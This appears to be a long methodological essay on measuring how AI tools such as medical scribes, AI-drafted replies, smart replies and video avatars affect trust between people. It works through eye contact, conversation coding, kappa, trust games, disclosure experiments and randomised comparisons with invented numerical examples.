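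Eighteen of the surveyed patients had also been in timed visits. Eleven of them said the doctor had focused on them more, and eye contact in the group's visits averaged 72.7%, compared with 63.1% in the same clinicians' visits without the scribe. The researchers took this as support for both measures. But they didn't compare eye contact between those eleven patients and the other seven, so the result doesn't show that the patients who received more eye contact were the ones who felt more attended to.

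Eye-tracking glasses can replace the observer's judgement. Jongerius, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Face Gaze by Physicians on Patient Trust*, had 16 Dutch hospital doctors wear the glasses during first meetings with 100 patients. Software determined whether the doctor was looking at a face in each 40-millisecond video frame. The researchers told the doctors that the study was about the use of electronic records, to make them less self-conscious about eye contact.

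An evaluator using eye-tracking glasses still has to choose how to measure eye contact. Suppose two doctors each look at the patient for six minutes out of ten, one in 360 one-second glances and the other in 60 six-second looks. Both spend the same share of the time looking at the patient, but the second may seem to stare. The Singapore study used the share of time, and Jongerius and colleagues used the average length of a look, so their results are not directly comparable. Neither study measured how much the patient looked back, although rapport depends on both people.

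### Coding what people say

The Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS) is a widely used method for counting what doctors and patients say to each other. A trained coder listens to a recording, divides it into complete thoughts ranging from a single word to a sentence, and assigns each thought to one of about 40 categories. "How long have you had the headaches?" would be a medical question, and "That must be frightening" would be an emotional response. The work is slow. Researchers coded about 20,000 utterances by hand for the South Korean study *Consultation time and communication patterns in outpatient care*.

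Researchers usually combine the counts into a few ratios. *Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations* defines verbal dominance as the clinician's statements divided by the parent's. If the clinician makes 240 statements and the parent makes 160, the ratio is 1.5. The study also uses a patient-centredness ratio, which compares talk about feelings, daily life and the family's own questions with the clinician's more strictly medical talk.

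A scribe can distort both ratios. Some doctors may start saying their findings aloud, such as that the patient's neck is not stiff, so that the software picks them up. Each finding adds a medical statement by the doctor, so verbal dominance rises and patient-centredness falls, even if the doctor is as interested in the patient as before. An evaluator could code these remarks separately and calculate the ratios with and without them.

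The counts also leave out tone. A doctor can say "I understand" kindly or to hurry the patient along, and the statement may get the same code either way. RIAS coders therefore also rate the overall emotional tone, in slices of three to five minutes according to *ConverSense*. These ratings can show that a visit started warmly and ended in a rush, but they are more subjective than the counts.

Two coders may put the same sentence in different categories, so researchers have to check how often they disagree. In *An Evaluation of Patient-Physician Communication Style During Telemedicine Consultations*, two people independently coded a 20% sample, and their results correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the category. However, coders can disagree even when their results are highly correlated. If one coder finds 1, 2 and 3 emotional statements in three visits and the other finds 2, 4 and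 6, the correlation is perfect, although the second coder finds twice as many.

Cohen's kappa compares two coders' labels directly and corrects for chance agreement. In this invented example, coders A and B each label the same 100 statements.

| | B: emotional | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: emotional | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A: other | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The coders agree on 84 statements. But each of them calls 20% of statements emotional, so if they had handed out these labels at random, they would both have said "emotional" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "other" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

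kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If B had labelled every statement "other", the two would still have agreed on 80 statements, but kappa would be 0. Anyone evaluating a scribe should calculate kappa separately for each category that matters, because expressions of empathy are rare and good agreement on routine medical questions can hide poor agreement on empathy.

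Coders should not know which visits used the scribe, but this is hard to arrange because they may hear typing in one recording and a request for consent to the scribe in another. The evaluator can cut the consent request but not the typing, and can ask the coders afterwards to guess which visits used the scribe. If they guess well, their expectations may have influenced the codes.

### How people respond to each other

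Counting categories shows what each person said but not whether they took up each other's ideas. *Group Communication Analysis* (Dowell, Nixon and Graesser, 2018) presents a method for measuring this in written conversations. A program turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, based on which words often occur together in a large collection of texts. The similarity between two lists is close to 1 if the messages are about the same thing and about 0 if they are unrelated.

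Responsivity is how similar a person's messages are to what others have recently written. In a group of three, if Anna's messages have an average similarity of 0.12 to Ben's recent messages and 0.08 to Chloe's, her responsivity is the average of the two, 0.10. Social impact is how similar other people's later messages are to that person's. Four more measures describe how much each person contributes, how consistent they are with their own earlier messages, how much new content they add and how much meaning they convey per word.

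In July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine published *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which used this method to study how an AI affects the people around it. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Undergraduates had 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Seventeen teams had three students each. Another 16 had two students and an AI, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and was given the persona of a teammate.

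The AI wrote more than anyone else in all 16 of its teams, but added less new information than the students. Students in these teams averaged 0.065 for responsivity, compared with 0.098 in the all-human teams, and 0.068 for social impact, compared with 0.099. They also reported less equal influence and a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), although the difference in belonging was of borderline statistical significance. The researchers found no sign that the communication gap grew during the session and concluded that it was there from the start.

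The AI teams had two humans and the all-human teams had three, so the experiment both added an AI and removed a person. A student with only one human teammate has fewer people to feel accepted by, whatever the AI does. The comparison can therefore show the effect of replacing a colleague with an AI, but not the effect of adding an AI to a conversation between two people, which is closer to a doctor and patient using an AI scribe. To measure that effect, the researchers would need a third set of teams with two students and no AI.

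The difference in team composition also affects the scores. Under the standard formula, a student's responsivity in an AI team is the average of their similarity to the other student and to the AI. If students responded to each other as much as in the all-human teams, at 0.098, but to the AI at 0.032, their average would be 0.065. That matches the published figure without any loss between the students. SmarterArticles presents the result as a loss between the two students, but the score can support that reading only if it leaves out the AI.

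Even when the AI is left out of the scoring, its messages could lower the students' scores while each student still answers the other's points. The method looks back over a fixed number of messages, and an AI that posts often fills some of that space and pushes the students' messages further apart. If there is no pair of student messages at a given distance, the formula enters a zero. An evaluator could remove the AI's messages and recalculate, or have people read a sample of exchanges and judge whether each reply responds to the other person's point.

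SmarterArticles also treats the students' lower participation in AI teams as a sign that the AI crowded them out. The standard participation score is a member's share of the messages minus an equal share, which is one third in a team of three. A team's scores always add up to zero, so the students average exactly zero in an all-human team and below zero whenever the AI writes more than a third of the messages. The gap therefore shows that the AI sent more than an equal share. The number of messages each student sent would be better evidence of whether the students wrote less.

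Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the experiment tested only one fairly weak AI, with a fixed persona, in newly formed teams. Students felt less valued in teams where the AI took up more of the conversation (correlation −0.52 across 16 teams). But the researchers did not vary how much the AI wrote, so this does not show that its talkativeness was the cause. Other work suggests that the AI's design matters. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), an unhelpful assistant with a robotic voice seemed to bring the human teammates closer together, because they could easily treat it as an outsider. When the unhelpful assistant sounded human, cohesion stayed low.

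It is reasonable to conclude that replacing a teammate with a talkative AI can be associated with weaker contact between the remaining people. It is still unclear how large the effect is, or whether it would occur if nobody had been replaced.

### Choices that cost something

The trust game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, requires people to risk money to show trust, whereas they can say they trust someone without risking anything. In a common version, two players each start with 10 coins. The first player may send any number of coins to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player then decides how many to send back, if any.

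Suppose the first player sends 6 coins and keeps 4. The second player receives 18, bringing their total to 28, and returns 9. The first player ends up with 13 coins and the second with 19, so both have more than the 10 they started with. If the second player had returned nothing, the first would have had 4 coins and the second 28. The number of coins sent measures trust in roughly the sense of Mayer and colleagues, because sending coins makes the first player vulnerable to someone they cannot control. The proportion returned, here half of the 18 received, measures how trustworthy the second player is.

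Someone may also send coins out of generosity or because they enjoy gambling. To separate generosity from trust, an experimenter can run a second version in which the receiver cannot return anything. If people send 2 coins on average in that version and 6 in the ordinary game, they send 4 of those 6 coins in the hope of a return.

The game works best in experiments with strangers, who might first exchange messages that an AI has or has not altered. It is less suitable for existing relationships. An employee may send a manager all 10 coins because refusing would be awkward, and a patient's willingness to risk coins reveals little about whether she believes her doctor's diagnosis. Evaluators can instead look there for choices that already require people to give something up.

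Telling a doctor about heavy drinking is one such choice. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* warns that worries about confidentiality may lead people to censor what they say. But the doctors interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* had the impression that patients had more freedom to express their concerns when the doctor did not have to type. Each could be true of some patients, so an evaluator has to count how often patients disclose such things.

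The medical record is a poor place to count disclosures, because a scribe may write down a passing remark about alcohol that a busy doctor would have left out. Disclosures could then appear to increase even if patients say less. Recording every visit for research would put a microphone in the room for patients without a scribe too. If the microphone is what makes people guarded, the two groups will look alike.

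A confidential questionnaire after the visit avoids both problems. All patients can be asked whether they drink more than a certain amount and whether they told the doctor. Suppose 30 patients in each group drink above that level. If 18 of them told the doctor in visits without the scribe and 12 in visits with it, the disclosure rate would be 60% without the scribe and 40% with it. The questionnaire should also ask whether the doctor brought the subject up, since patients disclose more when asked. Some patients will conceal their drinking on the questionnaire too, but random assignment would make this equally likely in both groups.

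Return visits are easy to count because clinics already record them, but attendance alone is weak evidence of trust. A patient may not return because she understood everything the first time. When patients do book again, their choice of doctor is more informative. A patient who could see another doctor tomorrow but waits a week for her own accepts a longer wait for the sake of the relationship. An evaluator could compare how often patients make this choice before and after their doctor starts using the scribe.

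Asking for help is also a risk, because an employee who asks a manager a basic question reveals ignorance. AI may lead employees to ask less often. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks, and participants described asking other people for help instead. A drop in requests may mean that employees no longer dare to ask or that the manager's instructions have become clearer. If employees stop asking routine questions but still bring their manager mistakes and conflicts, there is little reason to suspect a loss of trust.

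### Language models as coders

Coding transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (2026) used GPT-5 to divide medical visits into phases, extract the questions and estimate patients' questionnaire scores from what they said. A model can code thousands of visits in the time a person needs for a few, which would let an evaluator detect changes in rare events such as expressions of empathy.

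*An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (2025) compares a system called MOSAIC with human coding of 120 clinical transcripts. When a patient said that she had a girl at home and the clinician repeated "A girl", the system labelled this as a reflective statement, which the human coder had missed. The researchers also list an exchange that the system could not judge properly without hearing the voices. In another example, both the human coder and the system labelled a patient's remark that she struggles with headaches as an emotional response. The researchers count this as perfect agreement, but the patient was arguably just reporting a symptom, in which case both labels were wrong.

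Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because models with similar training may share the same habits and so can agree without being right. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three people with counselling training and two AI judges rated how far a counsellor's replies kept pursuing the goal of the conversation. The AI judges agreed well with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.73 (a measure that treats near misses as less serious than large disagreements). The people's average agreement was only 0.13, and one AI judge's agreement with the middle of their three ratings was 0.38.

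*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) proposes a more demanding comparison, in which a model should agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other and should struggle with the same texts. This avoids treating one person's codes as the truth. But if people agree at only 0.13, a model could meet the first condition and still be almost useless. Before testing a model, evaluators should therefore bring trained coders to reasonably good agreement, which may mean rewriting the category definitions or dropping a category.

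Evaluators also need to check the model's accuracy separately in visits with and without the scribe. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the transcripts that language models coded correctly were shorter on average than the ones they got wrong. If patients talk more when the doctor isn't typing, the model may make more mistakes in the scribe group. Suppose that doctors express empathy in half of all visits in both groups, and the model detects 90% of these cases without the scribe but 75% with it. It would detect empathy in 45% of visits without the scribe and 37.5% with it, and evaluators would mistake the model's errors for harm.

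To check the model's coding, the evaluator takes a random sample of visits from each group. Two trained people code the sample without seeing the model's answers, and the evaluator calculates kappa for every important category, both between the two people and between each person and the model. The model and its instructions must then stay the same for the rest of the study, because the effect of an update could be mistaken for a change in how doctors talk. The evaluator should also use the same transcription method for both groups, because a scribe's transcript may leave out hesitations and interruptions, which are some of the best evidence that a patient felt uneasy.

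### When behaviour and questionnaires disagree

Jongerius and colleagues found that patients whose doctors looked at them for longer scored slightly lower on the Wake Forest trust scale, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The analysis adjusted for patients' age, sex, education and social anxiety, and for whether a caregiver was present. Gaze showed no clear relationship with perceived empathy on the CARE measure.

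This is weak evidence that eye contact lowers trust, because the result was only just statistically significant (P = 0.048) and was not significant without the adjustments. The doctors may have looked longer at patients who were upset or already seemed distrustful, in which case the difficult conversation explains both the gaze and the low score. Some patients may also have felt stared at. Still, the study undermines the assumption that an evaluator can time eye contact instead of asking patients about trust.

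Suppose a clinic introduces a scribe and eye contact rises by seven percentage points, but patients' ratings of listening stay the same. Patients who had already given the top rating could not go any higher, so the evaluator should look at the others. If their ratings haven't changed either, the doctors' behaviour has changed with no detectable improvement in how attended to patients feel. The hypothesis was about that feeling, so the clinic should not report the extra eye contact as proof of a better relationship.

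If patients' ratings fall while eye contact and conversation stay the same, the cause may be something the behavioural measures don't cover, such as unease about the recording or a stricter idea of what counts as listening. Neither is a reason to dismiss the ratings, and interviews with some of the patients could show which one applies.

The most worrying combination is high ratings with fewer disclosures. A patient may think that her doctor listens well and still not mention her drinking because of the microphone. Her questionnaire answers would be accurate, since nobody asked what she had left out. The evaluator should give more weight to the disclosures than to the ratings, because a doctor who doesn't know about the drinking may prescribe a drug that is dangerous with alcohol.

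## Telling the effect of AI-written words from the effect of suspecting AI

A patient's unease about a recording comes from knowing that AI is involved, and it can lower her ratings even if the doctor behaves as before. Written messages raise the same problem but are easier to study, because researchers can change the words separately from the label that says who wrote them. Suppose a practice lets its doctors draft replies with AI, and patients' trust falls. The replies may be worse, or patients may dislike the idea of a machine writing them, even if the replies are better. A better model could fix poor wording, but it would not help if patients object to the use of AI.

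### Four groups instead of two

To separate the content effect from the suspicion effect, an evaluator has to vary whether AI wrote the message independently of whether the reader believes it did. The table shows invented average ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much readers trust a doctor after reading one reply.

| | Doctor wrote the reply | AI drafted the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Readers believe the doctor wrote it | 70 | 76 |
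| Readers believe AI drafted it | 62 | 64 |

Among readers who believe the doctor wrote the reply, the AI draft raises trust by 6 points over the doctor's own reply (from 70 to 76). Among those who believe AI drafted it, the gain is 2 points (from 62 to 64). The average content effect is +4. Believing that AI drafted the reply lowers trust in the doctor's own reply by 8 points (from 70 to 62) and in the AI draft by 12 (from 76 to 64), for an average suspicion effect of −10.

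The interaction is the difference between the two content effects, 2 − 6, or −4. It means readers give the better wording less credit when they think AI supplied it. If the interaction were zero, the evaluator could add the effect of the wording to the effect of suspecting AI.

A comparison of "AI" with "no AI" uses only two of the four cells, and the result depends on which two. A practice that uses AI without telling patients compares 76 with 70 and reports a gain of 6 points. A practice that labels its AI drafts compares 64 with 70 and reports a loss of 6 points, although the software and the replies are the same. Neither comparison includes the 62, the score for doctors who write every reply themselves but are wrongly suspected of using AI. If a fifth of patients suspected such doctors, their average would fall from 70 to 68.4. An evaluator comparing AI users with non-users would take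 68.4 as the normal level and miss the harm caused by suspicion.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) crossed authorship with labels in this way. Participants read relationship advice written by a person or a language model, with a label that named one or the other. In the second experiment, every page repeated the label next to a picture of a person or a robot. After the first experiment, the researchers predicted that readers' satisfaction would depend on who had written the advice, not on the label. That prediction may not hold for a doctor's replies, where patients also judge the person who chose to use AI.

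Two of the four groups get a false label, so the full design needs volunteers who agree to research that may mislead them and who are told the truth afterwards. A practice could not use this design on real replies to its patients.

### When readers don't know about the AI

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, measured the effect of the words alone. They took six LinkedIn posts written before 2020, so without ChatGPT, and had two language models rewrite each one under four instructions. The 214 participants each rated one original and three rewritten posts on five-point scales, with no mention of AI. Rewriting changed the average trust rating by 0.016 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125. Any average effect on posts like these is therefore probably smaller than about an eighth of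 a point.

Trust in the rewritten posts varied around the average, depending on the model and the instruction. Posts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.18 points higher for trust than those from a smaller model, Gemma3:4b. Trust was also 0.23 points higher when the model was told to add an idea that was not in the original than when it was only asked to refine the post. Readers gave more credit for content that the author had neither supplied nor checked, which would be worrying in a reply about a patient's medication. An evaluator should therefore test the model and instructions that doctors will use.

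Participants were poor at spotting the AI. When asked about authorship at the end, they identified 43% of the rewritten posts as AI-altered and thought that about as many were entirely human. Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't make its posts harder to spot. Participants identified 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% of the posts refined without that instruction.

AI can also change a conversation in progress. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The study randomized separately for each person whether the app offered smart replies, short suggested responses that the user can send with a click. Participants could not see whether a partner's message was a smart reply. On average, smart replies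 made up 14.3% of messages.

People choose whether to use the suggestions, and friendly people may choose differently from unfriendly ones. The researchers therefore used the random draw as an instrumental variable. In essence, they compared people whose partners could use smart replies with people whose partners could not, then divided the difference in ratings by the difference in use. Smart replies improved how people saw the partner who sent them. The researchers estimated that a partner who sent only smart replies would be rated 15.7 points higher on cooperation and 21.8 points higher on affiliation, or friendliness, than one who sent none, in scores built from seven-point answers. At the actual share of 14.3%, the increases come to about 2.2 and 3.1 points.

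The benefit probably depends on the cheerful tone of the suggestions. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, conversations were about 0.35 standard deviations more negative when the app suggested negative replies than when it suggested positive ones. An assistant that suggested curt replies could therefore do harm that nobody would trace to the software.

In the first experiment, people also judged their partners as less cooperative and less friendly the more they believed the partner had used smart replies. These beliefs were only weakly related to actual use (correlation 0.22), so the people judged more harshly were often not the heaviest users. Hohenstein and colleagues randomised access to the AI but not what people believed, so the link between belief and judgement is only a correlation. Someone who found a partner cold may have decided afterwards that the partner was using smart replies.

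### When readers believe AI was involved

In three experiments with Airbnb profiles, Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues (2019) kept the words the same and changed only what readers believed about the author. Hosts had written all the profiles, and participants rated each host's trustworthiness from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, one group believed that hosts had written every profile, and the other believed that AI had. The 389 participants gave the same average rating, 66.64, in both groups. In the second experiment, 197 participants learned that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. For each step up a six-point scale of suspicion, ratings were 2.5 points lower for the profiles that earlier readers had trusted most and about 0.8 points lower for those they had trusted least.

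The third experiment randomly assigned 208 participants to four groups. One group saw five profiles labelled as AI-generated, chosen because earlier readers had thought they sounded like AI, and five labelled as regular. In the group that believed hosts had written every profile, the AI-sounding profiles scored 1.8 points higher than the others. In the group that saw the labels, they scored 2.5 points lower, a swing of 4.4 points after rounding. Only about 2.4 points of that swing came from lower ratings of the AI-sounding profiles, which fell from 71.1 to 68.7. The rest came from higher ratings of the regular profiles, which could be due to chance. In another group, which had to guess who wrote each profile before rating the host, the AI-sounding profiles scored lower still, at 66.2. This is another reason to leave questions about AI until the end.

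Jakesch and colleagues call this loss of trust the Replicant Effect. It appeared only when participants thought that some hosts had used AI and others had not, perhaps because they then took AI use as a sign of what the individual host was like. An AI label might therefore matter less in a medical practice where every doctor uses AI than in one where half do.

Labels may also change what people infer about a sender's character from a message. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 399 people in two experiments to imagine a message from a friend called John. Some of them also saw a note that AI had helped write parts of it. ChatGPT had generated all the messages, so only the label differed.

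In the first experiment, 119 participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate like this, and then how likely a cold person would be. The score was the first rating divided by the sum of the two, so ratings of 6 and 2 give 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help to tell warm people from cold ones. The label lowered the average score for an apology from 0.75 to 0.50. The average for a message blaming the participant rose from 0.39 to 0.50, but this change could be due to chance.

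In the second experiment, 280 participants rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale. The label lowered the rating from 5.83 to 4.75 after an apology and from 5.59 to 4.76 after a thank-you message. These are large effects, of about 1.3 and 0.9 standard deviations. After bragging or blaming, participants rated John slightly warmer with the label, but neither difference was statistically significant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that labels weaken the evidence in both friendly and unfriendly messages. The support from unfriendly messages is weak, because the conclusion requires the label to raise warmth ratings, and the experiment didn't establish that it did. Still, an evaluator who tested only apologies and thank-you notes would probably overestimate the harm across all of a person's messages.

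Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) covered a wider range of tasks and found, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, 18% among investors who learned that a firm's advertisements used it, and 20% among clients of graphic designers. A percentage fall depends on where the rating scale starts, so these figures cannot be compared with the standard deviations above.

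How much the AI did also matters. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed 547 people a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, then told them who had written it. The table shows average trust in JT on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | JT alone | JT with AI help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Work email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |

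For the work email, AI help made no statistically significant difference to trust, but full AI authorship lowered it a great deal. Participants in the full-authorship group learned that JT had not helped or overseen the AI. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since JT had sent colleagues an opinion without contributing to it.

### Avatars in video calls

In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) ran two experiments with 2,000 participants in total. Each participant watched six clips, each about 40 seconds long, of people describing someone they knew. Three descriptions were true and three were lies. The clips showed the original video, a version with smoothed skin and a virtual background, or an animated avatar that resembled the speaker.

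Participants in the first experiment each saw only one type of video, while those in the second saw all three. The researchers converted trust ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Original | Retouched | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of video per viewer | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.485 |
| All three types mixed | 0.499 | 0.477 | 0.419 |

Avatars lowered trust in both experiments, but by about three times as much when viewers also saw real faces. In that mixed setting, avatars lowered trust by 0.08, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Retouching lowered trust only in that setting, and by much less than avatars did.

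Viewers nevertheless believed speakers with avatars about as often as other speakers, and their accuracy in telling truth from lies stayed between 51% and 54%. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall, and the experiments could have missed a change of one or two percentage points. Viewers relied less on eye contact and more on speech and the details of the story, and felt less sure of their judgements about avatars in the mixed setting.

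These experiments do not separate the content effect from the suspicion effect. An avatar hides the speaker's expressions and also shows that the speaker chose not to appear. But the avatars were the same in both experiments, so the larger loss in the mixed setting must come from the comparison with other speakers. A patient who sees one doctor's face on Monday and another doctor's avatar on Tuesday might react the same way.

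### Why a test can miss harm or exaggerate it

A blinded test, in which readers don't know which messages AI wrote, measures the content effect but cannot detect the harm of discovery. In the first table, a blinded test would show a gain of 6 points even if every patient learned about the AI a month later. Their trust might then be lower than the 64 in the table, because that figure describes readers who knew from the start. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article on the University of Arizona's website, Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell most when other people uncovered AI use that someone had kept quiet.

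A labelled vignette, or short imagined scenario, has the opposite weakness. Participants know little about the sender beyond one message and the fact that AI helped, so the label can dominate their judgement. In ordinary use, many readers never notice the AI. Suppose 20% of patients who receive AI drafts realise it and react like the labelled group in the first table. Average trust would be 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 64 = 73.6, still above the 70 for doctors who write their own replies. The gain would disappear only if at least half of the patients realised.

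When people have money at stake, the penalty may be smaller. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* describes two studies with 1,637 participants, based on the trust game. Some players could first write a message to win the other player's trust, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant made writing faster but had little or no effect on trust, even when the other player knew about it.

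The researchers therefore describe a higher return of trust per unit of writing time. That ratio is a poor measure of the relationship. If a message takes three minutes to write and brings in 6 coins, the return is 2 coins per minute. If AI cuts the writing to two minutes, the return rises to 3 coins per minute, although the other player trusts the sender no more. The time saved benefits the sender, but an evaluator should report it separately from trust.

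A study's choice of outcome can also make an AI label look harmless. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies changed readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of participants who saw an AI or human label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to persuasion. Readers persuaded by a labelled message may still think less of the person who sent it. For example, a doctor's advice labelled as AI-generated could persuade a patient to take her tablets but leave her feeling less cared for.

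It is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes normal. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* attributes the loss of trust to judgements that using AI is atypical, the person lacks commitment, and the work is inauthentic. If the main problem is that AI use seems unusual, the penalty should shrink as more people use it. But it could last if readers mostly mind that the sender made little effort, the explanation the review *Human 2.0?* favours, just as a form letter still feels impersonal to people who have received hundreds. Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among people who knew AI well and used it often, so familiarity alone may not remove it. Evaluators should repeat labelled tests every year or so rather than rely on reactions from 2019.

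### The dispute over disclosure

The main argument for disclosure is that the other party cannot judge a relationship properly without knowing who is speaking. Readers of the LinkedIn posts could not reliably detect AI, so most people will find out only if someone tells them. They also want to know. Sahebi and colleagues' participants rated the importance of disclosing AI help with writing at 5.4 out of 7 on average.

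How strongly people prefer open use of AI to secret use depends on how researchers ask. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) had 477 people in the UK rate both open and secret use of the same AI tools. Open use scored 3.41 out of 5 for acceptability and secret use scored 2.72. When 765 Americans each rated only one version, open use scored 56.9 out of 100 and secret use 53.6, a difference that could be due to chance. People may object to secrecy mainly when someone points it out, as a newspaper or a disappointed patient might.

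Disclosure also protects the user from being found out, a risk that grows over a long correspondence. If the recipient has a 1% chance of detecting each undisclosed AI draft, independently of the others, the chance of detecting at least one in 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A doctor who judged the risk from a single message would greatly underestimate it.

The argument against disclosure is that people trust senders less when they disclose that they used AI, which gives senders a reason to hide it. Sahebi and colleagues call this the disclosure paradox, because people also consider disclosure important. Their participants didn't see this tendency to trust senders less in themselves. When asked how they would view a text with such a disclosure, they answered 4.17 on average, on a scale where 4 meant neither more negatively nor more positively.

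A second objection is that a crude label such as "AI-assisted" can reduce trust unjustifiably, because patients may assume that a careful doctor was careless. Labeling only some messages may also lead readers to compare them with unlabeled ones, and this kind of comparison produced the Replicant Effect.

These are good objections to vague labels, but they don't justify secrecy, which would also protect doctors who never read their patients' messages. A careful doctor can describe what the software did and what the doctor did. The description may still reduce patients' trust somewhat, so the practice should find out by how much before choosing the wording.

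### Testing the wording and timing

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared disclosures of AI use in news articles and found that trust fell after detailed disclosures but not after one-line ones, although both led readers to check the sources more often. About two thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted a short notice with more detail available on request. News readers have no personal relationship with the journalist, so an evaluator would need to test whether patients react similarly.

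A medical practice could randomly assign patients to see different true descriptions of the same process. If the doctor reads each message, has AI draft the reply and then corrects it, one group might see "Written with AI assistance." Another might see "I read your message, used AI to draft this reply and checked it myself." A third could see the short version with a link to the longer one. The practice should then ask patients what they think the doctor did and how much they trust the doctor. The best wording gives patients an accurate picture and reduces their trust the least. The practice should reject any wording that preserves trust by making patients think the doctor wrote everything.

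Some patients will overlook the notice, and dropping them from the analysis can make the groups unequal. Sahebi and colleagues excluded people who could not say who had written the message, which removed 4.1% of those told the author was human but 22.3% of those told it was an AI. Their results held when they put everyone back in. An evaluator should also include everyone, because a notice that a fifth of patients miss will have less effect in practice too.

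An evaluator could test whether the timing of disclosure matters by having volunteers read an AI-drafted reply from a doctor and rate the doctor. The first group learns about the AI before reading. The second group rates the doctor, learns about the AI, and then rates the doctor again. The third group also rates the doctor twice but learns something unrelated in between, such as how the practice books appointments. Suppose the second group's average rating falls from 76 to 60 and the third's from 76 to 74. Rating twice accounts for 2 points of the second group's drop, so discovering the AI accounts for the other 14. If the first group's average is 64, early disclosure lowers the rating by 12 points from 76, and learning late is only slightly worse. A half-hour experiment probably understates the difference, because the volunteers have had little time to rely on a false belief.

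### From strangers to long relationships

Most of these experiments involved strangers or fictional people. Participants judged an Airbnb host from about 50 words, or a partner after seven minutes of texting. It isn't obvious whether a patient who has known her doctor for ten years would react more or less strongly than these participants did.

She has much more evidence about the doctor's character, so one message should matter less. The scores from Khadpe and colleagues allow a rough calculation, if we treat them as real probabilities. An unlabelled apology, at 0.75, is three times as likely to come from a warm person as from a cold one. A reader who thinks a stranger is equally likely to be warm or cold would be 75% sure of the stranger's warmth after reading it. A labelled apology is no evidence either way, so the reader would stay at 50%, which is 25 percentage points lower. A patient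 who is already 95% sure that her doctor is warm has odds of 19 to 1. An unlabelled apology raises them to 57 to 1, or about 98%, while a labelled one leaves her at 95%, a difference of only 3 points.

The calculation assumes that the label only weakens the message. For a long-standing patient, the use of AI may itself be bad news, because she expected personal replies and thought she had been getting them. She may also reread old messages and wonder which ones the doctor wrote, while a stranger has no old messages to doubt. A long-standing patient is also more likely than a stranger to notice the use of AI. The readers of the LinkedIn posts had never seen anything else by the same people, but a patient who is used to two-line replies will be surprised by four polished paragraphs.

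An evaluator could settle this by recruiting real pairs of people who have known each other for different lengths of time. One person in each pair would start drafting with AI. The other would rate their trust in that person beforehand, receive a truthful notice about the AI use in randomly assigned wording, and rate their trust again over several months. The evaluator should compare the change in each person's rating, because patients who have stayed with a doctor for ten years probably trusted that doctor more to begin with.

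## Designing a comparison between people with and without the assistant

Following patients for several months can show that their trust has changed, but not why. A bad flu season or a new booking system could lower everyone's ratings in the same month that a practice introduces a scribe. An evaluator therefore needs a second group of patients, followed over the same months, whose doctors don't have the scribe. The most reliable way to make the groups comparable is to choose at random which doctors get the scribe.

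UCLA Health, a Californian health system, ran this kind of comparison with 238 doctors from 14 specialties. From 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025, a third of them used Microsoft's AI scribe, DAX Copilot, a third used an AI scribe from the company Nabla, and a third wrote their notes as usual. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. Doctors with a scribe also tended to report less exhaustion from work.

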